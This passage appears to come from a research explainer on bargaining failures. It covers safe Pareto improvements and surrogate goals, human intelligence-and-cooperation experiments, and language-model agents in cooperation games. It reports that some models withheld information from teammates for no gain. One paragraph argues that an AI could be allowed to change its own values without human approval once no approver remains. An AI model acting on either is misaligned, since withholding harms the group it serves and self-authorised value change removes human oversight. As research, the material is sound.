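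Neither can be worse off in any row, so they can accept the change without agreeing on who would have won or what a fair split is.

The promise to bargain as before is essential. A bargainer who expects 10 from a collision instead of −40 will ask for 60 when only 60 per cent sure that the other will ask for 40. Suppose Anna and Ben are each 70 per cent sure. Without the fallback, they would both ask for 40 and get it. If they take the fallback into account when bargaining, they both ask for 60 and get 10, so the intended improvement leaves them both worse off.

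Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their version, the parties hand the bargaining to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. The parties make only two assumptions. A representative never chooses a move if another would be better whatever the opponent does, and representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Anna and Ben could then tell their representatives to value the museum outcome at −40. The representatives would face the same game as before and make the same demands, but Anna and Ben would get 10 from the museum outcome.

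A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Anna's AI is built to respond to a threat against something she doesn't care about exactly as it would to a threat against something she does. In Clifton's example, the threat she doesn't care about is to simulate clouds. Suppose Ben would otherwise threaten to burn down her warehouse. If simulating clouds costs him less and is just as likely to make her AI give in, he will threaten that instead. If the threat fails and he carries it out, Anna keeps her warehouse.

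The AI has to give in to threats about clouds almost exactly as readily as it gives in to threats against the warehouse. If it gives in less readily, Ben goes back to threatening the warehouse, and if it gives in more readily, Anna has invited more threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the AI doesn't need new values for this to work, only a policy of conceding equally often to both kinds of threat.

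### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Ben has to believe that Anna's representative really treats the museum outcome as a loss of 40, so he needs a good view of how the representative decides. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) think this is impossible when the decisions are made in the minds of people with a stake in the result. They propose commitments that an observer can check afterwards, so that a court or the parties' reputations could enforce them.

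One such commitment is a token game. Anna and Ben write their moves on slips of paper and turn them over at the same time. The slips have no effect of their own, but Anna and Ben have already committed to take certain real actions for each pair of slips. They choose these actions so that the token game has the same structure as the original game but gives them better outcomes.

A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), gives an example based on Chicken in which Ben can also concede outright, leaving Anna with 8 units and him with none. He would never do this in the ordinary game, since swerving always gives him more. But conceding produces 8 units in total, and no other outcome produces more than 6, so both can gain if Anna gives Ben some of her 8.

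| Slips | Ordinary payoffs | Token payoffs | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Anna dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Ben concedes, Anna pays him 3 |
| Anna swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Ben concedes, Anna pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Ben concedes, Anna pays him 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the old one plus 2.5. A driver therefore still has to be more than five-sixths sure that the other will swerve before daring, so the token game gives nobody a reason to be bolder. The drawback is that two drivers who both dare still crash 5 times in 12. If a collision did them no harm, they would play differently.

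Token games of this kind can't help with the demands for 40 or 60. The 60–40 and 40–60 splits already divide the full amount, so the token game has to leave both unchanged. But a change of scale that keeps 40 and 60 fixed also keeps every other number fixed, including the −40.

The 2026 paper's answer is to bring in an outsider. Anna and Ben always carry out a split that uses all 100 units. They then pay the outsider whatever their slips would have wasted, which is 180 if both slips read 60 and 20 if both read 40. If both read 60, Anna and Ben still end up with −40 each, so their incentives don't change. An outsider who expects each of them to ask for 60 one time in five would expect these payments to average 20. If the outsider pays that much in advance, Anna and Ben each gain 10 whatever happens.

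The scheme works only if the parties make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer can't influence how they play, and the price doesn't change what they think of each other. They could keep the price hidden until afterwards. They would also need reserves, because in a collision they owe the outsider 80 more than they have just divided.

### Programs that renegotiate

The promise to bargain as before is easier to keep if it is written into a program. DiGiovanni and colleagues study renegotiation programs, which have a default way of bargaining and a procedure for when it fails. Anna's program first checks whether Ben's is also set to renegotiate. If it isn't, Anna's program plays its default. If it is, her program works out what would happen if both played their defaults. When that result is wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match,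 the programs carry them out, and otherwise the default result stands.

The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a joint successor. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent, and by default one of them responds to the clash by setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, the AIs would make the same demands but replace the device with an ordinary struggle for control, which is still a conflict but far better for both.

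Agreeing on an improvement could be as hard as agreeing on a split, so the programs can propose sets of outcomes instead. Suppose Anna and Ben may now claim any share of the 100 units, and each still loses 40 if their claims collide. Anna accepts any outcome that gives Ben no more than 30, and Ben accepts any outcome that gives Anna no more than 20. The best outcome they both accept is 20 for her and 30 for him, which wastes half the units but avoids the lawsuit. This method resembles Yudkowsky's proposal of successively worse offers, but he did not prove that each party would choose to take part.

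DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, each party is willing to use a program that guarantees each side at least what it would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. So nobody does worse than if they had given in completely. With the three meeting times, the guarantee is 1 each, the same as meeting at the third time. When Anna and Ben can claim any share, the worst efficient outcome for either is to get nothing, so the guarantee is 0 instead of −40. The guarantee is worth more when the range of efficient deals is narrow.

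Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, explain why a party would accept this. Suppose Anna adds to her list a fallback that gives Ben no more than he would get by surrendering. The fallback helps both of them if they would otherwise fail to reach a deal, and changes nothing if they would reach one anyway. Since Ben can get as much by surrendering, the fallback gives him no reason to strike Anna's favourite outcomes off his own list, though a more generous one might. Anna's program also adds the fallback only against opponents with whom she would otherwise do worse, because against others it might replace a better result.

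The proof needs several conditions:

- Both parties choose their programs independently, before seeing the other's.
- Each program can read the other perfectly, and the parties know each other's payoffs.
- Each party is certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding this limited fallback to its list.
- A party that expects to do equally well with and without the fallback includes it.

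Strengthening the guarantee requires further assumptions. If Anna thinks Ben will almost certainly either propose his own favourite split as the fallback or accept hers, her best choice may be to propose hers. Their fallback proposals then conflict, just as their original demands did.

### Would agents agree to a fallback?

Choosing among improvements is therefore a bargain too. Anna might want a fallback that leaves 15 for her and 5 for Ben, while he might want the reverse. The guarantee above partly solves this problem. The 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld gives some idea of how often it arises. They generated 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine moves per player, and looked for several kinds of safe improvements.

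| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Only one player can gain | Both have the same favourite | Their favourites differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Giving the representatives different goals seldom helps, but when it does, the parties almost never have anything to argue about. Payments make improvements far more common, but they also let each party ask for a bigger share of the gain. With payments, when both parties can gain, they prefer different improvements in more than three cases out of five. These figures come from random tables of numbers, which real disputes don't resemble, and real parties may hide how much an improvement is worth to them. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than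 for predicting how often any of them would succeed.

A more serious worry is that people who expect a fallback if bargaining fails will take bigger risks. Suppose Anna and Ben can only demand 40 or 60, and the fallback guarantees each of them 40. Asking for 60 then brings either 60 or 40, while asking for 40 brings 40, so if they take the guarantee into account, they lose nothing by asking for 60. The programs might be required to ignore the fallback, but Anna and Ben could still have written greedier programs because they knew about it.

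The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that parties will refuse to join an arrangement that encourages higher demands, so anyone who wants the benefit has to avoid raising theirs. It is considering two tests. The easier one requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side joins. The stricter one requires that they also not depend on whether the agent expected the other side to join when it set its demands. That would be much harder to verify, because the expectation could have influenced years of earlier decisions, including how a developer trained its AI. The Center says it is still unclear which test agents would insist on.

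This is also why timing matters for surrogate goals. If Anna's AI adopts the surrogate goal first, it won't want the surrogate threatened when it sets her demands. If the demands come first, whoever sets them may already know that the coming threats won't hurt.

Agents could also lose the option of adopting a surrogate goal before they understand it. In one of the Center's examples, a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution against the AI drifting from its purpose, but if a war between AIs has killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could keep the option open at little risk by allowing the AI to adopt one when no human is left to ask.

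The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. It reports anecdotally that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given plenty of background material. It plans to test when models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements later.

### What real agents would lack

All of this depends on agents having the right abilities in time. Clifton's worry that AGIs could start a conflict before they can inspect one another applies to fallbacks too. If two AIs lock in their demands this year and learn to check each other's code next year, each may already have ruled out the renegotiation that would have prevented a conflict. Clifton suggests that agents could guard against this with layered commitments. If their first commitments clash, they move to a second bargaining procedure,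 and if they clash again there, to a third. The agents would still have to set up these layers before the first clash.

Reading code is also easier than understanding it. McAfee's program only has to compare two texts, but an agent dealing with strangers has to work out what their programs will do. The theorems assume that every program finishes when it runs against any other. An agent with enough computing power to simulate a large AI system at length would still need to be sure that it had been given the real system.

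Even finding an improvement can be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) considered parties who make a game safer by giving up some of their moves. Deciding whether any such sacrifice would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every large game. But a computer can quickly find the best token game with randomised outcomes, even when the payoff table is large. Someone has to write down the table first, though, and real negotiators seldom know all their options.

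Agents with limited computing power can also use some of it to gain a bargaining advantage. *Bargaining with Limited Computation* (2001), by Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm, models two agents that each have a problem too hard to solve exactly, such as planning delivery routes, and might save money by pooling their work. Until a deadline, each can spend its computing time on its own problem, the joint one, or its rival's. Studying the rival's problem produces no better routes, but it shows how little the rival would accept. In some cases, the only equilibrium is inefficient, even though both agents use their computing time as well as they can.

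## People grouped by intelligence-test score in repeated games

People also differ in computing power, so if ability prevents bargaining failures, those who score high on intelligence tests should get better results when they deal with one another. Economists have looked for this effect mainly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The same two people play several rounds, so a player who doesn't cooperate in one round can expect the other to do the same later.

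Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared experiments of this kind run at numerous universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Because the study compared schools rather than individual players, other differences between the schools' students could have produced the same pattern.

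In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar.

### Two groups and four games

The participants were mostly students at the University of Warwick with no training in game theory. On the first day they took a version of Raven's test, in which they chose which of eight images completed the pattern in a grid. The test uses no words, and psychologists often measure general reasoning with it. A day or two later, the half with the higher scores played in one session and the other half in another. Proto and colleagues didn't tell them how they had been sorted. When asked afterwards, only one or two people in about 100 guessed.

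Each person played many games, each with a new anonymous partner. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Each point was worth 0.4 pence.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. In the Stag Hunt, each player got 48 if both hunted stag. A player who hunted hare got 25 whatever the other did, and a player who hunted stag alone got nothing.

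In the third game, Battle of the Sexes, the players disagree only over which deal to make. One outcome gives the first player 48 and the second 25, another does the reverse, and both get nothing if they don't settle on the same one. The fairest solution is to alternate between the two outcomes.

The researchers designed the fourth game themselves, and it has the same structure as Chicken. If both players yield, each gets 48. If only one yields, that player gets 12 and the other gets 52. If neither yields, each gets 10.

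| Game | Good outcome | Immediate effect of departing from it | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 48 each | Gain of 2 | Large |
| Chicken-like game | 48 each | Gain of 4 | Clear |
| Stag Hunt | 48 each | Loss of 23 | None found |
| Battle of the Sexes | 48 and 25, taking turns | Loss of 25 or 48 | None in average payoff |

### Where the score mattered

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two groups' cooperation rates were statistically equal for roughly the first 20 rounds. They then gradually diverged, until the higher-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40 per cent. In the Chicken-like game, higher-scoring pairs also reached the compromise of 48 each more often than lower-scoring pairs, and the difference grew over time. Lower-scoring pairs more often ended with one player getting 52 and the other 12.

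In the Stag Hunt, both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups soon learned to hunt stags and kept doing so. In Battle of the Sexes, the two groups reached one of the two good outcomes about equally often and earned about the same. Higher-scoring pairs took turns between those outcomes more often, by over 10 percentage points, while lower-scoring pairs were more likely to repeat the same one. The two payoffs add up to 73 in either outcome, so taking turns didn't increase the total gain but did divide it more evenly.

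Higher scorers were not simply more inclined to cooperate. When Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 75 to 50 per cent, cooperation was low among both higher and lower scorers, except in one higher-scoring session.

The payoffs help to explain why. Suppose each player chooses between two plans: always break the deal, or keep it until the other player breaks it and then break it too. The table shows each plan's average payoff per round.

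| Chance of another round | Both keep until broken | Keeps until broken, against a player who always breaks | Always breaks, against a player who keeps until broken | Both always break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 48 | 21.75 | 31.25 | 25 |
| 50% | 48 | 18.5 | 37.5 | 25 |

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player gains by switching strategy if both always break the deal, or if each keeps it until the other breaks it. Repetition therefore makes the game a kind of Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best if enough others do it too. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, keeping the deal is the better choice if at least 16 per cent of partners are willing to keep it. With a 50 per cent chance, at least 38 per cent must be willing.

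By the end of the 75 per cent sessions, an estimated 44 per cent of the lower-scoring players always broke the deal, compared with 4 per cent of the higher-scoring ones. This lost the lower-scoring players points, because most of their partners were willing to cooperate. They earned 29 points a round by always breaking the deal, and would have earned 36 by keeping it until their partner broke it.

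Part of this gap comes from practice, because higher-scoring players decided faster and so played more games. After equal numbers of games, 21 per cent of higher-scoring players always broke the deal, compared with 43 per cent of lower-scoring players.

At that point, players with higher test scores could expect about 40 points a round, and those with lower scores about 34. Most of this gap came from how the other players in each group behaved. A player using the best available strategy would have averaged 42.4 points in the higher-scoring group but only 36.8 in the lower-scoring one, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap. A clever player could therefore do little alone to improve their results in a group whose members had learned to distrust one another.

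Personality mattered less than intelligence. When the researchers grouped other students by agreeableness, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference soon became small. Groups high in conscientiousness cooperated less, apparently because the trait includes caution and cooperating first risks a payoff of only 12.

### Sticking to a plan

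Proto and colleagues think that higher scorers did better mainly because they carried out their plans more consistently. They compare failures to do so to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but doesn't apply it. In one test, people read out letters from one side of a screen and must switch sides when a minus sign appears. People with lower intelligence scores more often ignore the sign, even though they can explain what it means.

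A similar lapse in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be to defect for an extra 2 points after a round in which both players cooperated. This is almost always a bad idea, because the partner will usually retaliate. In the Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes, a player who departs from a successful pattern immediately loses points, so there is no temptation to do it.

The players' choices broadly fit this account. After a round of mutual cooperation, lower scorers were more likely to break the deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to stop yielding in the Chicken-like game. Each lapse made the next partner slightly warier, and small differences built up over the session. Higher scorers also took longer to decide to break a deal than to keep it, as if keeping it had become a habit, while lower scorers showed no clear difference in decision time.

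The evidence that scores don't matter in the other two games is weaker. Players in those games departed from a successful pattern so rarely (less than 1 per cent of the time in the Stag Hunt) that the estimates are imprecise. In Battle of the Sexes, higher scorers may also have departed from one less often.

Consistency also can't explain differences in games that people play only once. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Burks and co-authors in which one player could send money to another and hope for some of it back. Standard theory predicts that a selfish player will send nothing, but higher scorers sent more. As receivers, they gave more back to generous senders and less to stingy ones.

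### Mixing the groups

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to deal with others of different abilities. A more able player might exploit the others, teach them to cooperate, or give up on them. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested which of these happens with 214 people in Heidelberg, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma and a 75 per cent chance of another round. They again sorted half the participants by test score, but this time put the rest in mixed groups.

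The sorted groups behaved much as they had at Warwick. The table compares them with the mixed groups over the first 20 games.

| Group | Cooperation, compared with mixed groups | Points per round, compared with mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scorers only | 10 percentage points higher | 2.5 more |
| Lower scorers only | 22 percentage points lower | 5.6 fewer |

Mixing the two groups helped lower scorers more than it hurt higher scorers, and raised the average. After the first 20 games, higher scorers no longer gained a statistically significant advantage from playing among themselves, while lower scorers still did much worse on their own. About 13 per cent of the time, lower scorers in mixed groups followed a strategy of always breaking the deal, compared with 29 per cent when they played only each other.

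Higher scorers in mixed groups taught partly by punishing. If they cooperated and their partner didn't, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round than higher scorers who played among themselves. The researchers explain this by the number of mistakes that players could expect from their partners. They estimated that, when players were grouped by score, higher scorers made choices that didn't fit their own plan 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for lower scorers.

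These rates add up over several rounds. Two players who both intend to cooperate for four rounds make eight choices between them. If slips are independent, at least one will occur in about 20 per cent of games at the first rate and 45 per cent at the second.

The harm from a slip depends on how the other player responds. Under the grim trigger plan, a player keeps the deal until the partner breaks it once, then breaks it for the rest of the game. Under tit-for-tat, a player starts by keeping the deal and then copies the partner's last move. Two players who never slip each get 48 per round under either plan, so the plans do equally well. When slips are possible, grim trigger lowers payoffs because a single slip can end cooperation for good.

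In the model of Proto and colleagues, people become less forgiving as mistakes become more common. Members of a population gradually switch to whichever plan does best against the current mix of plans. With very few mistakes, tit-for-tat prevails from the widest range of starting mixes. As mistakes become more frequent, forgiveness brings less benefit because a forgiven partner may soon slip again. More starting mixes then lead to everyone always breaking the deal, and the range that leads to grim trigger grows relative to the range that leads to tit-for-tat.

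Other experiments suggest that the source of mistakes matters. In a 2012 study by Fudenberg and co-authors, people became more lenient when a computer sometimes changed players' moves at random. Punishment can't prevent that kind of mistake, but it may make a careless partner concentrate. Lower scorers in the mixed groups did make fewer mistakes, about 4.2 per cent, and their partners' harsher play may be one reason.

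### Knowing who the other player is

Players in these experiments generally didn't know their partners' scores. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players the scores in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell because higher scorers had less trust in lower-scoring partners. In a version of Battle of the Sexes where the two players' payoffs were fairly close, players settled on a good outcome less often because higher scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred.

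Higher scorers did well when they knew nothing about their partners, but did worse once they believed they had an advantage. The information was accurate and both sides had it, but it gave higher scorers a reason to expect the others to give way, as in the earlier example where Anna demands 60 because she thinks Ben will probably settle for 40.

What players are told may matter. In two early sessions at Warwick, Proto and colleagues told people their own score and the average in the room, and cooperation didn't seem to change. Two sessions are too few to settle the question. Three economists worked on all of these studies, so results from an independent team would be valuable.

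### How far this applies to bargaining

The experiments provide good evidence that ability can help people keep a deal when breaking it would bring a small gain now and a larger loss later. They provide less evidence about how people reach a deal. The rules fixed every payoff in advance, so nobody could propose a different split. In three of the four games, one outcome gave both players 48, so they had no reason to argue about whether it was fair. Everyone also knew all the payoffs, unlike a buyer and seller who hide their prices from each other.

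The stakes were small too. Breaking a deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned a player an extra 0.8 pence, and when both players broke it, each earned about 9 pence less that round than if both had cooperated. A larger gain from breaking a deal might make people concentrate harder, or it might lead more of them to give in to temptation.

Players couldn't make binding commitments and could only threaten to cooperate less in later rounds of the same game. They moved on to a new partner after four rounds on average. A declining state can't rely on this kind of retaliation if its rival may soon be strong enough to eliminate it. Taking turns in Battle of the Sexes also works only if the game is repeated, and two countries that claim the same holy site may not get another round.

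Consistency helps people keep a deal they have made, but it could be harmful while they are still disputing which deal to make. Someone who never drops a demand for 60 per cent could prevent an agreement.

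## Language-model agents in games of cooperation and bargaining

Economists can compare how people with different test scores play a game, but they can't make someone cleverer and run the game again. They can come close with language models by having a weaker and a stronger model play the same game. In 2025, Li and Shirado, and separately Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that models trained to reason step by step cooperated less than models that answer directly. Later experiments suggest that the rules of the game, the instructions and the developer's training matter at least as much as ability.

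### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had language models play four games in which players can gain by letting others down:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing.
- In the Public Goods game, each of three players keeps one unit or puts it in a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally.
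- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
- In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The six players were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and older GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. Tewolde and colleagues told each player to maximise its own points, and tried every combination of players.

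To make the games comparable, all payoffs are put on one scale, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. On this scale, a lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma scores −1 and a lone defector scores 2.

They then changed the rules in several ways. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can look up what a new partner did recently. A fuller version also describes what the partner's earlier partners had done. With a mediator, players can let a third party decide for them according to a public plan. With a contract, payments between the players depend on what they do. The models designed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

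| Rules | Average score | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the single games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and scored −0.13, the lowest score of the six models.

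The last column comes from a simulation of users who switch to whichever model earns the most. All models start with equal shares, and those with above-average payoffs gain share over 1,000 steps. Selection removes the few cooperators when there are no added rules, but with repetition, mediators or contracts it removes the models that handle the rules badly, and cooperation becomes almost complete. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this test for reputation, because players there have no fixed partners and so there is no score for each pairing.

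### Why the theory didn't predict these differences

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if an outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the original game, then each of these sets of rules has an equilibrium that reaches it, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. For the simpler reputation scheme, they prove this only for a weaker kind of equilibrium, which allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, because a player can't gain by behaving differently if everyone else defects whatever happens and rejects any contract.

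The rules differ in how much a player must rely on the others. As in the human experiments, a player in a repeated game benefits from keeping the deal only if enough partners are willing to keep it too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with an 80 per cent chance of another round, Anna benefits only if there is more than a one in four chance that Ben is willing to keep the deal.

Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating then brings Anna 2 points whatever Ben does, and defecting brings her 1, so she no longer needs to predict his choice. A mediator can do nearly as well if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Anna then never does worse by delegating than by defecting herself. The mediator works much like McAfee's program, except that the players don't have to submit matching code.

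This is probably partly why contracts and mediators worked best. The models were also fairly good at designing them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, and in the Public Goods game 94 per cent did. One sound proposal was usually enough, since the players could vote for it. In the Trust game, most models got the contract right only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

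Reputation requires the most from other players, because a stranger has to reward Anna for treating someone else well. The models didn't do this. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record at all. A defection on Anna's record is also ambiguous, because she may have been punishing a defector. The fuller records were meant to resolve this ambiguity, but the models cooperated less when given them, and more when the records covered fewer rounds.

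### Longer memories

In most repeated games, more memory shouldn't hurt, since a player can always ignore what it remembers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* with seven openly available models, including GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Mistral-7B. Each model played the same four kinds of game against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

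Models that could see no past rounds mostly defected. Many cooperated most when they could see between one and five rounds, and less as their memory grew. Cooperation declined this way in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or higher however much the models remembered.

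Liu and colleagues think cooperation falls because players keep seeing past defections. One defection provokes another, and both stay in the instructions of a player with a long memory for many rounds. When the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long invented record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so the length of the text wasn't the main problem. The result resembles the human experiments in which unforgiving strategies did badly once players made mistakes.

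Cooperation usually fell less when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. What they reasoned about also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the Public Goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, the model then cooperated 15 to 79 percentage points more often across the four games, three of which were not in the training examples. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate by imitation.

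### Does ability make models less cooperative?

In the single games in *CoopEval*, the oldest model was the most cooperative, which seems to fit this idea, but the small Qwen model and the version of Gemini that didn't reason also defected. More importantly, the models were instructed to maximise their own points, and in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does.

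Although the newer models were worse than GPT-4o at cooperating against their own interest, they were better at recognising when cooperation served it. When mediators made cooperation worthwhile, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

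Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict of interest between agents, which is necessary for finding out whether capable models are unwilling to help. They used teams of ten agents, all running the same model. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could ask for what it lacked and send copies of what it had, and it lost nothing by doing either. The agents were told to maximise the revenue of the whole group. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

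OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of that, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. But the paper's title overstates its result. Across the eight models tested, performance had almost no correlation with general ability as measured by users' ratings (*r* = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Yadav and colleagues then tested separately whether the agents were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. In one version, a program made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to reply. In another, a program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right things and finish their tasks.

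| Model | Ordinary runs | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

(Each figure is a percentage of the 204 tasks.)

The models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when they only had to ask, but badly when they only had to reply. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. The two o3 models barely differ here, so the gap between them in the ordinary runs doesn't show that the stronger one is less willing to help. The poor result for o3-mini is puzzling, because it answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary runs. The program requested every missing piece from every holder in every round, and some models may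 have coped badly with so many messages.

Paying agents a small bonus for each truthful reply improved the performance of models that withheld information, and spelling out the best procedure roughly doubled the output of models whose only problem was doing the task badly. If a small bonus is enough to make a model help, its earlier failure to help probably wasn't a fixed result of its ability.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in auctions and other contests, when coordinating, and when guessing several steps ahead. But in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation rose across successive versions of one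 product line and fell across those of another.

| Product line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50% (GPT-4o Mini) | 39% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 6% (GPT-5 Mini) |
| Google's Flash models | 8% (Gemini 2.0) | 29% (Gemini 2.5) | 57% (Gemini 3) |

If greater ability generally lowered cooperation, both lines should have declined. More plausibly, the two companies changed their training in different ways, though the experiment can't show which changes were responsible.

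Affonso goes further and argues that the developer matters more than a model's size or generation. The published averages support this only modestly. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in cooperation, while dividing them into two groups, the nine frontier models and the 16 mostly cheaper ones, accounts for about 36 per cent. The frontier models averaged 55 per cent cooperation, against 30 per cent for the others. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the frontier models played only against simple fixed strategies, while the others also played each other. Still, it doesn't support the idea that stronger models cooperate less.

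The rates also depend heavily on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected almost every time in the single-round games of *CoopEval*, but cooperated 69 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Affonso didn't test at scale how different stated goals would change the results.

Two models with similar cooperation rates can behave differently near the end of a game. The players knew there would be ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not have reasoned that defecting at the end is safe. Thinking ahead makes a player cooperate less in this game, but it made Mistral-7B cooperate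 more in the long games of Liu and colleagues, where another round was almost certain.

The newest models in Affonso's comparison were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. Rates changed by more than 40 percentage points within a single product line, so the old rates are a poor guide to how newer models behave.

### Asking for a share

In the games so far, the good outcome has been fairly obvious, and the difficulty has been resisting the temptation to depart from it. Affonso's comparison includes a different kind of problem, Anna and Ben's division of 100 units. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent of the total on average, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. In the ultimatum game, where one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, close to the human average of about 40,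 and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

Among the models that played each other, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. A model's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't predict the size of its demands.

Most of these demands are cautious. Two demands of 36 per cent would leave 28 per cent unclaimed. In Chicken, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on a measure of how often they took the risky option. These agents were far from the race to make firm demands that some theorists worry about. But they couldn't bind themselves in advance, and no developer had trained them specially to win such games.

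### Contracts that agents write for themselves

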